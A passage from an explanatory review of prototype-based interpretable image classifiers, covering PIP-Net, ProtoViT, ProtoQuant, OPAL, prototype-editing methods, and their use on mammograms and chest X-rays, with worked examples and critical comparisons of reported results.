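L_T = −(average over prototypes of log(tanh(S_d) + ε)),

where S_d is the sum of prototype d's presence scores over a small batch of images, tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1, and ε is a tiny constant. A prototype that appears nowhere in the batch adds a large penalty. One clear appearance reduces the penalty to about 0.27 and three reduce it to 0.005, so the term barely distinguishes common prototypes from very common ones.

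After ten epochs, the program adds the usual classification loss L_C and trains the whole network for 60 more, minimising

2 × L_C + 5 × L_A + 2 × L_T.

The first stage can also use unlabelled images, which is useful where expert labels are expensive.

Take a simplified network for breast masses with three prototypes and two classes:

| Prototype | Presence score | Weight for spiculated | Weight for circumscribed |
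|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 0.9 | 5 | 0 |
| Dense centre | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Smooth edge | 0.1 | 0 | 6 |

The spiculated score is 0.9 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.1, and the circumscribed score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.4. During training, softmax would turn these scores into a 99% probability for "spiculated", leaving little error to reduce unnecessary weights. PIP-Net therefore first replaces each score s with log(s² + 1), which lowers the probability to 93%. The larger remaining error continues to reduce the weights that raise the wrong class's score.

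In use, PIP-Net shows the class scores without softmax, so it can abstain. Suppose someone submits a photograph of a hand, and the presence scores are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, which give class scores of 0.20 and 0.11. Softmax would turn these into a 52% probability for "spiculated", which looks like a close call between two diagnoses. Without softmax, the low scores show that the network found almost no evidence for either.

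Nauta and colleagues tested abstention by setting thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. A network trained on cats and dogs then wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. A hospital would need harder tests, such as scans of the right organ with a disease missing from the training set. The shares at each location add up to 1, so the network can abstain only if the shares for unfamiliar patches are divided among many prototypes or go to prototypes with little weight for any class.

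The table compares the designs on bird images. Purity is the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that contain the same bird part, averaged over all prototypes.

| Network | Prototypes in total | Prototypes per explanation | Accuracy | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 2,000 | 79.2% | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 400 | 74.7% | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 | 85.5% | 0.36 |
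| ProtoTree | 202 | 8 | 82.2% | 0.14 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 731 | 12 | 82.0% | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 495 | 10 | 84.3% | 0.93 |

PIP-Net's explanation for the predicted species alone contains only four or five prototypes. The comparison with ProtoPNet somewhat favours PIP-Net, because the count excludes PIP-Net prototypes with presence scores of 0.1 or less but includes every ProtoPNet prototype. The two models also use different backbones.

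ProtoTree and ProtoPool have the fewest prototypes in the table but also the lowest purity, so a smaller set does not guarantee clearer prototypes. Their purity may be low because each prototype has to serve several classes.

Part of PIP-Net's purity comes from its finer grid. It modifies the last layers of the backbone to produce 26 by 26 cells instead of 7 by 7. When Janusz and colleagues restored the coarse grid and retrained only the last stage of the backbone, purity fell to 0.34. Purity also does not measure which property of a part matters, and the hue test described earlier showed that PIP-Net relies heavily on colour.

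On a broader set of 158 everyday classes, PIP-Net scored 85%, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt.

### Newer backbones and already trained models

*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProtoViT, which adapts prototypes to vision transformers. Each prototype consists of up to four small vectors. The network pairs the most similar small vector and latent patch, sets both aside, and then looks for the next pair among patches within one cell of the last, so the matches can follow a curved beak or wing. Training also drops small vectors that differ too much from the others in their prototype.

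ProtoViT still has ten prototypes per class. Its similarity scores are more stable than ProtoPNet's, but its highlighted locations change almost as much. In the test that altered only pixels outside the box, the scores changed by 2.9%, compared with 23.7% for ProtoPNet, and the locations changed by 21.7%, compared with 24.0%.

ProtoQuant, by Janusz and colleagues, keeps a trained backbone fixed, which roughly halves the time per epoch. It learns a codebook of vectors, each of which moves towards the latent patches closest to it. A layer like PIP-Net's then makes the codes compete at each location and adds up their presence scores with non-negative weights. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 everyday classes, ProtoQuant scored 77.9% with ResNet-50, 3 points below the plain network.

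However, ProtoQuant gives longer explanations. With its full codebook, it scored 87.8% on birds in one test, but only 67.2% when each species was limited to its ten highest-weighted codes. Further training raised accuracy to 86.1%. Each code also resembles an average of many patches, so unlike a projected prototype, it may not equal the encoding of any real patch.

Other methods add prototypes to a trained classifier without changing its predictions. According to *OPAL*, such prototypes can be no better than the features the classifier has already learned. To avoid this limit, OPAL trains the backbone around fixed prototypes. Each class has five prototypes, and the prototypes of all classes are at right angles to one another. The model predicts the class whose five presence scores have the largest sum.

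This simplicity has drawbacks. OPAL can't share prototypes between classes, gives every class the same number, and so far works only with convolutional backbones. It also rescales each image's scores to a fixed overall length. PIP-Net omits such rescaling because it can inflate near-zero scores and make it harder to tell when an image is unfamiliar.

| Network and backbone | Birds | Plain backbone | Cars | Plain backbone |
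|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT, DeiT-Small | 85.4% | 84.3% | 91.8% | 90.1% |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small | 86.9% | 86.9% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6% | 88.4% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| OPAL, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6% | 84.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% |

All four networks score close to or above their plain counterparts, but the plain networks' scores again vary. The score of the plain DeiT-Small on birds differs by 2.6 points between the first two rows.

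### Correcting a network by hand

An expert may want to remove a prototype that shows a printed label instead of anatomy. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduced ProtoPDebug for this purpose. A user looks at the training images that each prototype matches best and marks each match as something to forget or keep. The program cuts out the highlighted region, encodes it, and retrains the network with two extra loss terms, one penalising prototypes that resemble forbidden regions and one rewarding resemblance to regions worth keeping. The cycle repeats until the user finds no more faults.

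One mark applies to all images, so marking takes less work than outlining the relevant pixels in each image. The user can also forbid a feature for some classes only, since snow, for example, may be valid evidence for "winter" but not for "wolf". However, the method relies on the highlighted region, and if the box is in the wrong place, the user may train the network to ignore a useful feature.

Retraining is slow and may not remove the fault. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, instead keep the backbone and prototypes fixed and search for other last-layer weights that work nearly as well. They allow each prototype to count only for its own class, which reduces 400,000 weights to 2,000 for the birds. Near the best weights w*, they approximate the training loss by

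loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*),

where the matrix H describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights change, alone or in pairs. All weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with many dimensions. Removing a prototype means finding a point in the ellipsoid where its weight is 0.

Suppose two overlapping prototypes both have a best weight of 1, and changing their weights by a and b raises the loss by ½(a² + 1.8ab + b²). Removing the first means a = −1. The loss then rises by 0.5 if the second weight stays the same, but by only 0.095 if it increases to 1.9. If the loss may rise by at most 0.1, the program can therefore remove the first prototype by increasing the second weight. If the prototypes did not overlap, the 1.8ab term would disappear and the loss would rise by at least 0.5 whatever the second weight, so the program would warn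 the user that it can't remove the first.

Preparing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes in 18 tests, and each removal took seconds. Users can also require a minimum weight for a prototype they trust, though only after they finish removing others.

To test the method with people, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. They asked 31 online participants to remove the prototypes that focused on the squares. Participants removed 81 on average. The researchers then applied the same removals with other methods:

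| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Set the weights to 0 | Almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Penalise the weights and retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| Rashomon set | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

The Rashomon method lost about as little accuracy as retraining the last layer, but it was faster and ensured that the removed prototypes had no weight. ProtoPDebug's average was slightly better, though its results varied widely. Coloured squares are much easier to spot than most faults in a medical network.

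The researchers also edited a network that sorts skin lesions into seven categories. Of its 21 prototypes, ten either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them changed test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned against removing the tenth, which also seemed to focus on the wrong thing. When the researchers removed it anyway and repeated the other edits, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

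This warning is useful, but a clinician could misread it. The method preserves performance on the training data, so it tends to keep shortcuts that work well there. If the program rejects a request to remove a prototype of a ruler or a printed label, the network may depend on that shortcut and need better training data. Even a successful removal leaves the backbone unchanged, so other prototypes may still partly reflect the same shortcut.

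### The state of the field

For their survey, Elhadri and colleagues started with 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and kept 53 from 17 leading venues, published between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 42 deal with images. They sort the open problems into four groups:

- Prototypes: networks learn too many, and people often can't tell what they mean or why they match.
- Methodology: training is complicated, repeated runs produce different prototypes, and researchers don't agree on how to evaluate explanations.
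- Generalisation: most work concerns sorting small images into similar classes. Typical inputs are 224 pixels wide, whereas mammograms have millions of pixels.
- Safety and use in practice: networks learn shortcuts, lack convenient interfaces, and can get worse when users give mistaken or malicious feedback.

The survey lists proposed remedies for the first three groups but found no work that addresses the fourth. It gives accuracy as one reason the networks have not displaced post-hoc explanation. The 2026 results for ProtoQuant and OPAL weaken that argument, at least for birds and cars, but neither network shows users which property of a matched part produced the score. The survey covers few medical journals, so it is a better guide to research on the method than to the method's use in hospitals.

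## Adding radiologists' annotations in mammography

Barnett and colleagues tried to prevent faults during training, rather than correct them afterwards as ProtoPDebug and the Rashomon method do. Their mammogram network, IAIA-BL ("interpretable AI algorithm for breast lesions"), learns from images on which a radiologist has marked the relevant parts.

### Deciding whether to biopsy a mass

When a mammogram shows a mass, the radiologist decides whether to recommend a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample to test for cancer. Any mass with more than a 2% chance of being malignant should get one, and most biopsies after screening find no cancer. A network that outputs only a probability is of little use here, because 5% and 95% lead to the same recommendation. Barnett and colleagues therefore wanted the network to give reasons that a radiologist could check.

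They based those reasons on the mass margin, the edge where the mass meets the surrounding tissue. Radiologists describe it with five terms from BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's standard vocabulary for breast imaging. A circumscribed margin is sharply defined and usually indicates a benign mass, while a spiculated margin has radiating lines and often indicates cancer. An indistinct margin is blurred, a microlobulated margin has small scallops, and an obscured margin is hidden by other tissue.

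The data included 1,136 images of masses from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. Barnett and colleagues excluded 579 images of obscured masses, which usually require further imaging, and 41 of microlobulated masses, which were too few for the network to learn from. They used 438 of the remaining 516 images for training and 78 for testing. The training set had more images per class than the bird collection's, but far fewer in total than the roughly 6,000 bird photographs used for training.

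With so few images, a network can easily learn shortcuts, such as using breast density as a rough guide to a patient's age. In the ordinary ProtoPNet that Barnett and colleagues tried first, some of the prototypes for spiculated masses showed healthy tissue. *An interpretable CNN-based model for mass classification in mammography* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a network without prototypes, which often responded to specks of calcium or dense tissue instead of the mass.

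### From margin to malignancy

IAIA-BL relies on a radiologist to locate the mass by drawing a box around it. The developers then crop the image to that box plus a border. In an early test on public mammograms, adding 100 pixels on each side raised the AUROC for recognising spiculated margins from 0.64 to 0.80.

The backbone is a VGG-16 without its final max-pooling layer, so it produces a 14 by 14 feature grid instead of 7 by 7. The network starts with five prototypes for each of the three margin types. Removing duplicates leaves 11 of the 15.

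ProtoPNet would keep only the highest of the 196 similarity scores for each prototype. IAIA-BL averages the nine highest, about the top 5%, because the margin runs around the mass and usually crosses several patches. Suppose one image has a single patch at a squared distance of 0.01 from a spiculated prototype and all its other patches at 4. A second image has nine patches at 0.1. The highest score is 4.61 for the first image and 2.40 for the second, so ProtoPNet would score the first higher. The average of the top nine is 0.71 for the first and 2.40 for the second, so IAIA-BL scores the second higher because its mass has spikes in many places.

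Averaging also makes training more stable, because each image adjusts the network through nine patches instead of one. The drawback is that a score no longer comes from a single location, and a feature confined to one cell contributes little to it.

One layer turns the prototype scores into three margin scores, C for circumscribed, I for indistinct and S for spiculated. A second layer turns these into a probability of malignancy:

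total = −16 × C − 10 × I + 6 × S,

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(total − 155) / 100)).

Suppose a mass scores 5 for its own margin type and −5 for the other two. The predicted probability of malignancy is about 10% if the mass is circumscribed, 18% if it is indistinct and 51% if it is spiculated. The order makes medical sense, but all three values are above 2%, so the recommendation would be the same.

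The formula is short enough to check by hand, but it is easy to misread. Raising the indistinct score alone lowers the probability of malignancy, and Barnett and colleagues take the −10 to mean that a high indistinct score points to a benign mass. But a mass with an indistinct margin also tends to have a low circumscribed score, which raises the probability again, as in the example. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) states that indistinct margins moderately raise the risk.

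### The fine-annotation loss

A radiologist marked 30 training images, outlining the parts of the margin that justify its label, such as the spikes. Moffett and colleagues count 15 marked lesions, five of each type, and the two counts would be consistent if most lesions appeared in two views. For the other training images, the program uses only the box around the mass.

*Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), a shorter paper on the same network, gives the penalty as

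penalty = CrossEntropy + 0.8 × Clst + 0.08 × Sep + 0.001 × Fine.

The first three terms work as in ProtoPNet, except that Clst and Sep use the average of the nine smallest squared distances. The last term is the fine-annotation loss:

The fine-annotation loss is summed over all images that radiologists have annotated. Each image contributes ‖M ⊙ A‖ for every prototype of its class and ‖A‖ for every other prototype. Here A is the prototype's activation map, scaled up to the size of the image, and M is a mask that is 0 on the pixels the radiologist marked as relevant and 1 elsewhere. The loss therefore penalizes prototypes of the image's class only for activating outside the marked region, and penalizes all other prototypes for activating anywhere in the image.

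A is the prototype's activation map, enlarged to the size of the image. M is a mask that equals 0 at the pixels the radiologist marked and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squares.

If an image has three pixels with activations of 5, 3 and 4, and the radiologist marked only the first, a prototype of the correct class gets a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5, because the mask removes the marked pixel. A prototype of another class gets √(5² + 3² + 4²), or about 7.1. The loss therefore penalizes prototypes of the correct class only for matching outside the marked area, and prototypes of other classes for matching anywhere.

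Each training batch combines 75 images that have only boxes with 10 that have detailed markings, so the few detailed images influence every step. Training then runs in this order:

1. Train the backbone and the prototypes with the penalty above.
2. Project each prototype onto the nearest latent patch of its class.
3. Fit the layer that turns prototype scores into margin scores.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the margin predictions stop improving, then fit the malignancy layer.

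The developers never return to the earlier steps after fitting the malignancy layer. If they did, the network might learn to classify a mass as spiculated because something else in the image suggested cancer.

### Results on the Duke images

Barnett and colleagues use activation precision to measure whether prototypes match relevant tissue. They take the top 5% of pixels in a prototype's activation map and calculate what share lies inside the area the radiologist marked. The table compares IAIA-BL with an ordinary ProtoPNet and with a plain VGG-16, whose heat maps come from GradCAM.

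| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Highlighted pixels within the mass | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Highlighted pixels within the relevant part of the margin | 41% | 24% | 21% |

IAIA-BL classified the margin type correctly for 83% of the masses. The confidence intervals for the three AUROCs overlap, so 78 test images are too few to rank the networks by accuracy. Moffett and colleagues later found a bug in the VGG-16 comparison and retrained that network. They report its new AUROC as 0.92 in the text but 0.95 in the table. The share of its highlighted pixels that fell within the mass rose to 64%.

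IAIA-BL differs from ProtoPNet in both its annotations and its averaging, so the table doesn't show the effect of each separately. Barnett and colleagues' tests on validation images give a little evidence about the annotations. Networks trained without the fine-annotation loss had lower activation precision, but some of them were among the best at predicting the margin. The annotations seem to have improved the location of prototype matches more than the network's accuracy.

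Activation precision also makes IAIA-BL look somewhat better than it is, because the fine-annotation loss trains the network to reduce the same activation map that the metric uses outside the marked area. Each cell of the map also has a receptive field that extends beyond the cell, so a precision of 94% does not prove that the surrounding tissue had no effect.

The network's margin labels agreed with the radiologist's more closely than radiologists agreed with one another in earlier studies. The network's Cohen's kappa was 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for pairs of radiologists (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). However, the network was trained on the same radiologist's labels, which gave it an advantage over another radiologist who had learned to label margins independently.

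IAIA-BL predicted malignancy with an AUROC of 0.84, close to the 0.87 of a plain VGG-16 that could use the whole image. Radiologists reached 0.91. They had more information about the patients but worked on consumer-grade screens.

In one case, IAIA-BL misclassified a spiculated mass as circumscribed. The explanation highlighted only a smooth part of the mass's edge, so a radiologist who saw the spikes elsewhere would have had a clear reason to reject the classification.

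### Looking for smaller features

IAIA-BL's highlights often cover the whole mass, so the radiologist must work out which part of the edge mattered. Yang, Kishore and colleagues (2024) tried to narrow the highlights with a feature pyramid in *FPN-IAIA-BL*. The pyramid combines the fine grids of a backbone's early layers with the complex patterns that its late layers detect. It does this by enlarging each coarse grid and adding it to the next finer one. This gives four levels, from 14 by 14 cells to 56 by 56, and the developers assign each prototype to one level. In a 224-pixel image, the smallest cells cover 4 by 4 pixels, compared with 16 by 16 in IAIA-BL.

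The new network measures similarity by angle and, like ProtoPool, subtracts the average of the activation map. It also trains on 200 image crops that contain no mass, to discourage it from choosing a margin type by elimination.

A radiologist set the penalties for each kind of wrong match. Yang and colleagues write that it is worse for a spiculated prototype to match a circumscribed mass than the reverse, perhaps because spiculated masses can have smooth stretches. But within the marked area, their published coefficients penalise only a circumscribed prototype matching a spiculated mass, so the text and the table are inconsistent.

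In the example images, the prototypes pick out short stretches of the margin, most precisely at the second-finest level. But the average AUROC fell to 0.88, and the network classified 59 of the 78 test masses correctly (76%). It recognised only 14 of 25 circumscribed masses, though it mistook just one of 19 spiculated masses for a circumscribed one. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the larger architecture, which is harder to train.

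Prototypes of indistinct mass margins often matched tissue outside the mass, probably because healthy breast tissue has soft boundaries too. A small patch of blurred edge may not contain enough information to show whether it belongs to a mass.

### Tests at other institutions

Moffett and colleagues tested the original IAIA-BL, without retraining, on 103 images from Emory University and 425 from iCAD, a company that sells mammography software. The iCAD labels record only whether a margin is spiculated. In the table, "location" is the share of highlighted pixels inside the box around the mass.

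| | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL, margin AUROC | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| ProtoPNet, margin AUROC | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| VGG-16, margin AUROC | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| IAIA-BL, location | 94% | 100% | 92% |
| ProtoPNet, location | 56% | 77% | 55% |
| VGG-16 with GradCAM, location | 64% | 72% | 16% |

All three networks lost much of their ability to recognise margins, so the cause probably lies in the data rather than the prototypes. Most of the Duke test images, for instance, came from GE machines, while all the Emory images came from Hologic machines. Different radiologists also labelled the margins at each site, and radiologists often disagree about margins. Differences in labelling can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC for malignancy, which is determined by biopsy, also fell by an average of 0.12.

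At Emory, IAIA-BL still matched the mass, but it often matched the wrong kind of margin. Because the highlight is in the right place, a radiologist would have to compare the margins to catch such a mistake. Moffett and colleagues conclude that interpretability can carry over to new hospitals even when performance does not, but this is true only of location. Avoiding healthy tissue had been one of the main reasons to expect the network to work elsewhere, but in this test it gave no advantage over the plain network.

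### What the annotations cost

The detailed markings took little work because they covered only 30 images, but the method needs much more from experts. Radiologists also had to draw a box around every mass and label its margin. Moffett and colleagues note that most public mammogram collections lack margin labels, which makes such a network hard to train and test. For the fully labelled collection in *MammoExpert* (2026), nine senior radiologists each annotated 150 to 200 cases, recording the location, shape, margin, density and calcifications, and a panel then reviewed the results.

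Outlines can also help networks that have no prototypes. Li and colleagues first trained a network on plain silhouettes of masses, then trained it on mammograms with a penalty for activation maps that differed from those for the silhouettes. Accuracy in separating benign from malignant masses rose from 67.9% to 86.1% on a set of 274. This method needs an outline of every training mass, whereas IAIA-BL needs only boxes for most of them.

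Editing a finished network takes less expert time than annotating images. In a bird-classification experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, participants took an average of 34 minutes to remove the faulty prototypes and produce a corrected network. But removing a prototype of healthy tissue does not teach the backbone to recognise spiculated (spiky) mass margins, so editing works only if the network has already learned enough useful prototypes.

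IAIA-BL can also use only features that radiologists have already named, so it would miss a sign of cancer that has no name yet. It estimates malignancy from the margin of the mass alone, without using the mass's shape or any calcifications. Fides Schwartz, the radiologist who made the detailed markings, doubts that this limitation matters much. In Pratt School of Engineering's *The First AI Breast Cancer Sleuth That Shows Its Work* (2022), she says that computers probably only rarely find something people can't see. The Duke results can't show whether she is right, because the difference between 0.84 and 0.87 is well within the uncertainty of a test on 75 masses.

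A more immediate limit is that using only three margin types excluded more than half of the original masses. *Fine Annotation Loss and Top-k Analysis in Interpretable Models* (Kim, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to all five BI-RADS margin types, including obscured margins, and examines how the annotation loss and the averaging affect performance. A network that covers obscured masses could be used on far more patients, but the edges its prototypes are supposed to match are partly hidden in those masses.

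## Accuracy and prototype quality across other medical images

IAIA-BL learned from a radiologist's outlines of the relevant tissue. Most other medical prototypical-part networks are trained with only one label per image, such as "malignant" or "fracture", and must learn which parts are relevant. Their developers therefore need to check whether the prototypes show medically relevant parts, differ from one another and match in the right place, in addition to whether the network classifies as well as one without prototypes. Few studies measure these properties of the prototypes, and many show only a few example images.

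### Counting the useful prototypes in mammograms

*Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2024) measures both accuracy and prototype quality on whole mammograms, so the networks have to find the lesions as well as classify them. It compares a plain ConvNeXt with three prototype-based networks built on the same backbone: ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and BRAIxProtoPNet++. The last is a version of ProtoPNet that also learns from a second, plain network and takes each prototype from a different training image.

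The table shows the average AUROC over three training runs on each of three public datasets. CBIS-DDSM and CMMD label cases as benign or malignant, while VinDr-Mammo uses five grades of suspicion.

| Network | CBIS-DDSM | CMMD | VinDr-Mammo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ConvNeXt | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| BRAIxProtoPNet++ | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| PIP-Net | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

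The prototype-based networks usually scored 0.01 to 0.05 lower, but BRAIxProtoPNet++ scored higher on CMMD. Results varied by up to 0.02 between runs, so the smallest gaps may be due to chance.

To test the prototypes, Pathak and colleagues used CBIS-DDSM, which comes with detailed annotations of each abnormality. They divided the abnormalities into 132 kinds, such as "oval mass with a circumscribed margin". For each prototype, they took the ten training patches that matched it best and calculated four measures:

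- Relevance is the share of prototypes for which at least one of the ten patches contains the centre of an annotated abnormality.
- Purity is the largest share of a prototype's ten patches that show the same category of abnormality, averaged over the relevant prototypes.
- Uniqueness is the number of different kinds that the relevant prototypes represent, divided by the number of relevant prototypes.
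- Coverage is the number of different kinds represented, divided by 132.

In one run of PIP-Net, 16 of 48 prototypes were relevant, a relevance of 33%. They represented 10 of the 132 kinds of abnormality, so uniqueness was 10/16, or 63%, and coverage was 8%. In one run of BRAIxProtoPNet++, 135 of 400 prototypes were relevant and represented 33 kinds, so relevance was 34%, uniqueness 24% and coverage 25%. Uniqueness thus favours networks with few prototypes and is informative only alongside coverage.

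| Average over three runs | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes in use | 400 | 400 | 90 |
| Relevance | 36% | 30% | 28% |
| Purity: mass or calcification | 37% | 22% | 31% |
| Purity: type of mass margin | 34% | 33% | 38% |
| Uniqueness | 13% | 31% | 53% |
| Coverage | 12% | 25% | 10% |
| Overlap of top match with the lesion | 4% | 4% | 7% |

About two-thirds of the prototypes failed the relevance test, which required only one of a prototype's ten best-matching patches to show an abnormality. Some prototypes showed normal tissue or the black background, and several of ProtoPNet's prototypes on CMMD showed the same chest muscle. Even among the relevant prototypes, an average of fewer than four of the ten patches showed the same type of abnormality, so a radiologist who learned what a prototype meant from one scan could easily misread it on the next.

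The overlap figures understate how well the patches locate lesions, because every patch was 130 pixels wide. Overlap is the area shared by the patch and the lesion, divided by the total area they cover together, so a lesion 50 pixels wide would score only 15% even if it lay entirely inside the patch. GMIC, a black-box network that picks out suspicious regions, scored 5% on the same images.

Pathak and colleagues also checked whether each relevant prototype had its highest weight for the class in which the type of abnormality it shows is more common. This was true of 52% of ProtoPNet's relevant prototypes and 65% of PIP-Net's. With two classes, random weights would be right about half the time.

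These networks were nearly as accurate as the plain network, although most of their prototypes missed the lesions. Elhadri and colleagues make a similar criticism of medical prototypes in general, but cite only one study for it.

In 2022, Carloni and colleagues asked an experienced radiologist to judge a ProtoPNet for breast masses by reviewing the prototypes, the matched patches and the explanations as a whole. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes the explanations as compelling for a radiologist and also reports better classification. A favourable review by one expert is weaker evidence than a count over all prototypes because it is open to confirmation bias.

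### Chest X-rays and signs of different sizes

A radiologist needs to see the whole heart to judge whether it is enlarged, but a lung nodule may be a small spot. ProtoPNet compares areas of one fixed size, which cannot suit both. *XProtoNet* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) lets the network learn the size and shape of the area.

For each prototype, XProtoNet gives every cell u of the feature grid a number M_u between 0 and 1. These numbers form an occurrence map, which marks where the sign is likely to appear. The network uses them to combine the cells' feature vectors F_u into a single vector:

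f = M_1 × F_1 + M_2 × F_2 + … + M_n × F_n,

where n is the number of cells. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between f and the prototype, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

Suppose a grid has four cells with the vectors (2, 0), (2, 2), (0, 4) and (0, 4), and the occurrence map is 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Then f is (3, 1), and its similarity to the prototype (1, 0) is 0.95. If the network averaged all four cells equally, the similarity would be only 0.37, because the two irrelevant cells would dominate. The similarity doesn't depend on the length of f, so a large area and a small one with the same pattern get the same score.

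One penalty keeps the occurrence map small, and another keeps it aligned with the anatomy when the image is resized. Projection replaces each prototype with the most similar feature vector f from a training image, so the user sees an outlined area of a real X-ray. The outline shows which cells the network used, but each cell's receptive field can extend beyond the outline.

Kim and colleagues tested XProtoNet on the NIH collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labeled for 14 diseases. They compared it with versions that used a fixed area, and all the models had a ResNet-50 backbone.

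| Area compared with the prototype | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 by 1 cell | 0.786 |
| 3 by 3 cells | 0.792 |
| 5 by 5 cells | 0.772 |
| Whole image | 0.789 |
| Learned area (XProtoNet) | 0.820 |

The learned area gave the best result for every disease, but nearly half of its average gain over the 3 by 3 version came from hernia, where the AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.896. The average gain across the other 13 diseases was about 0.017.

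Kim and colleagues didn't train a plain ResNet-50 under the same conditions as XProtoNet, so their study doesn't show how the prototypes affect accuracy. They compare XProtoNet with published results for other networks with that backbone, which scored 0.745 and 0.814. Differences in training could account for part of either gap.

XProtoNet needs few prototypes per disease. Kim, Kim and colleagues report in *Supplementary Material for XProtoNet* (2021) that the average AUROC was 0.812 with one prototype per disease, 0.820 with three or four, and 0.816 with seven. They suggest that signs of a disease vary less than the parts of everyday objects. With three prototypes per disease, a clinician could look through all of them.

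The study uses only example pictures to show where the prototypes match. In one, the fixed-area version's prototype for an enlarged heart showed only part of the heart and matched a patient without the condition, with a similarity of 0.775. XProtoNet's prototype showed almost the whole heart and gave that patient a negative score. The official test set includes 984 boxes around signs of disease, which would have allowed a systematic count, but the study does not report one.

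In another experiment, Kim and colleagues required prototypes to come from inside the boxes. The average AUROC was 0.850 with this requirement and 0.849 without it, on a different data split from the one above. This suggests that developers who have some boxes can rule out many irrelevant prototypes without losing accuracy.

### When one image shows several diseases

Chest X-rays often show more than one disease, so networks designed to choose a single class can fail on them. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) trained ProtoPNet and PIP-Net on CheXpert, a collection of 223,414 chest X-rays with 14 labels. They used the published code with its default settings.

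MedicalPatchNet, a network without prototypes, cuts the X-ray into 64 squares, classifies each square separately with the same backbone, and averages the logits. Each square's logit therefore depends only on the pixels inside it.

The localisation measurements used 668 test images on which radiologists had outlined ten of the findings. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the highest point of the heat map falls inside the outline.

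| Method | Average AUROC, 14 labels | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain EfficientNetV2-S with GradCAM | 0.911 | 37.6% |
| MedicalPatchNet | 0.902 | 48.5% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.502 | Not measured |
| PIP-Net | Usable for only 2 labels | Not measured |
| Radiologist | – | 81.4% |

ProtoPNet did no better than guessing. PIP-Net reached an AUROC of 0.837 for "no finding" and 0.613 for support devices such as tubes. The study lists a score of 0 for the other 12 labels. These zeros probably indicate a failure to produce usable scores, since a true AUROC of 0 would mean a perfectly reversed ranking. Wienholt and colleagues didn't measure where these two networks' prototypes matched, because the locations would mean little if the predictions were wrong.

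They suspect the training objective was at fault. If a patient has both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, the image should match prototypes of both, but ProtoPNet's separation term discourages this. PIP-Net's default training similarly favours a single label.

The XProtoNet study supports this explanation. Its fixed-area versions follow ProtoPNet but treat each disease as a separate yes-or-no question, and they scored between 0.77 and 0.79 on 14 diseases. The images and labels differed, but a gap this large suggests that prototypes can work for chest X-rays if developers adapt the training. Wienholt and colleagues couldn't include XProtoNet in their comparison because its code was not public.

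MedicalPatchNet's advantage in localisation depends on the measure. The average overlap between its whole highlighted area and the outline was 6.9%, against 5.4% for the best saliency method. This average includes false alarms and missed findings. For correctly detected findings alone, GradCAM++, a variant of GradCAM, did better, with 23.8% against MedicalPatchNet's 16.8%. MedicalPatchNet's hit rate for fluid around the lungs also varied with size, from 79% for the larger areas to 35% for the smaller ones.

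Separate squares can also lose context. The AUROC for pneumonia rose from 0.815 with squares 64 pixels wide to 0.906 with squares 256 pixels wide, but the wider squares give a much coarser map.

A localisation score depends on both the network and its explanation, so a low hit rate does not necessarily mean that the explanation is wrong. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a network that detects fractures only from the letter "R" in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful heat map would highlight the letter and never score a hit, while a map that highlighted bones at random would sometimes score one. In a real example, the network wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung, and the heat maps from all four methods pointed to a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition.

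### Finding shortcuts and switching them off

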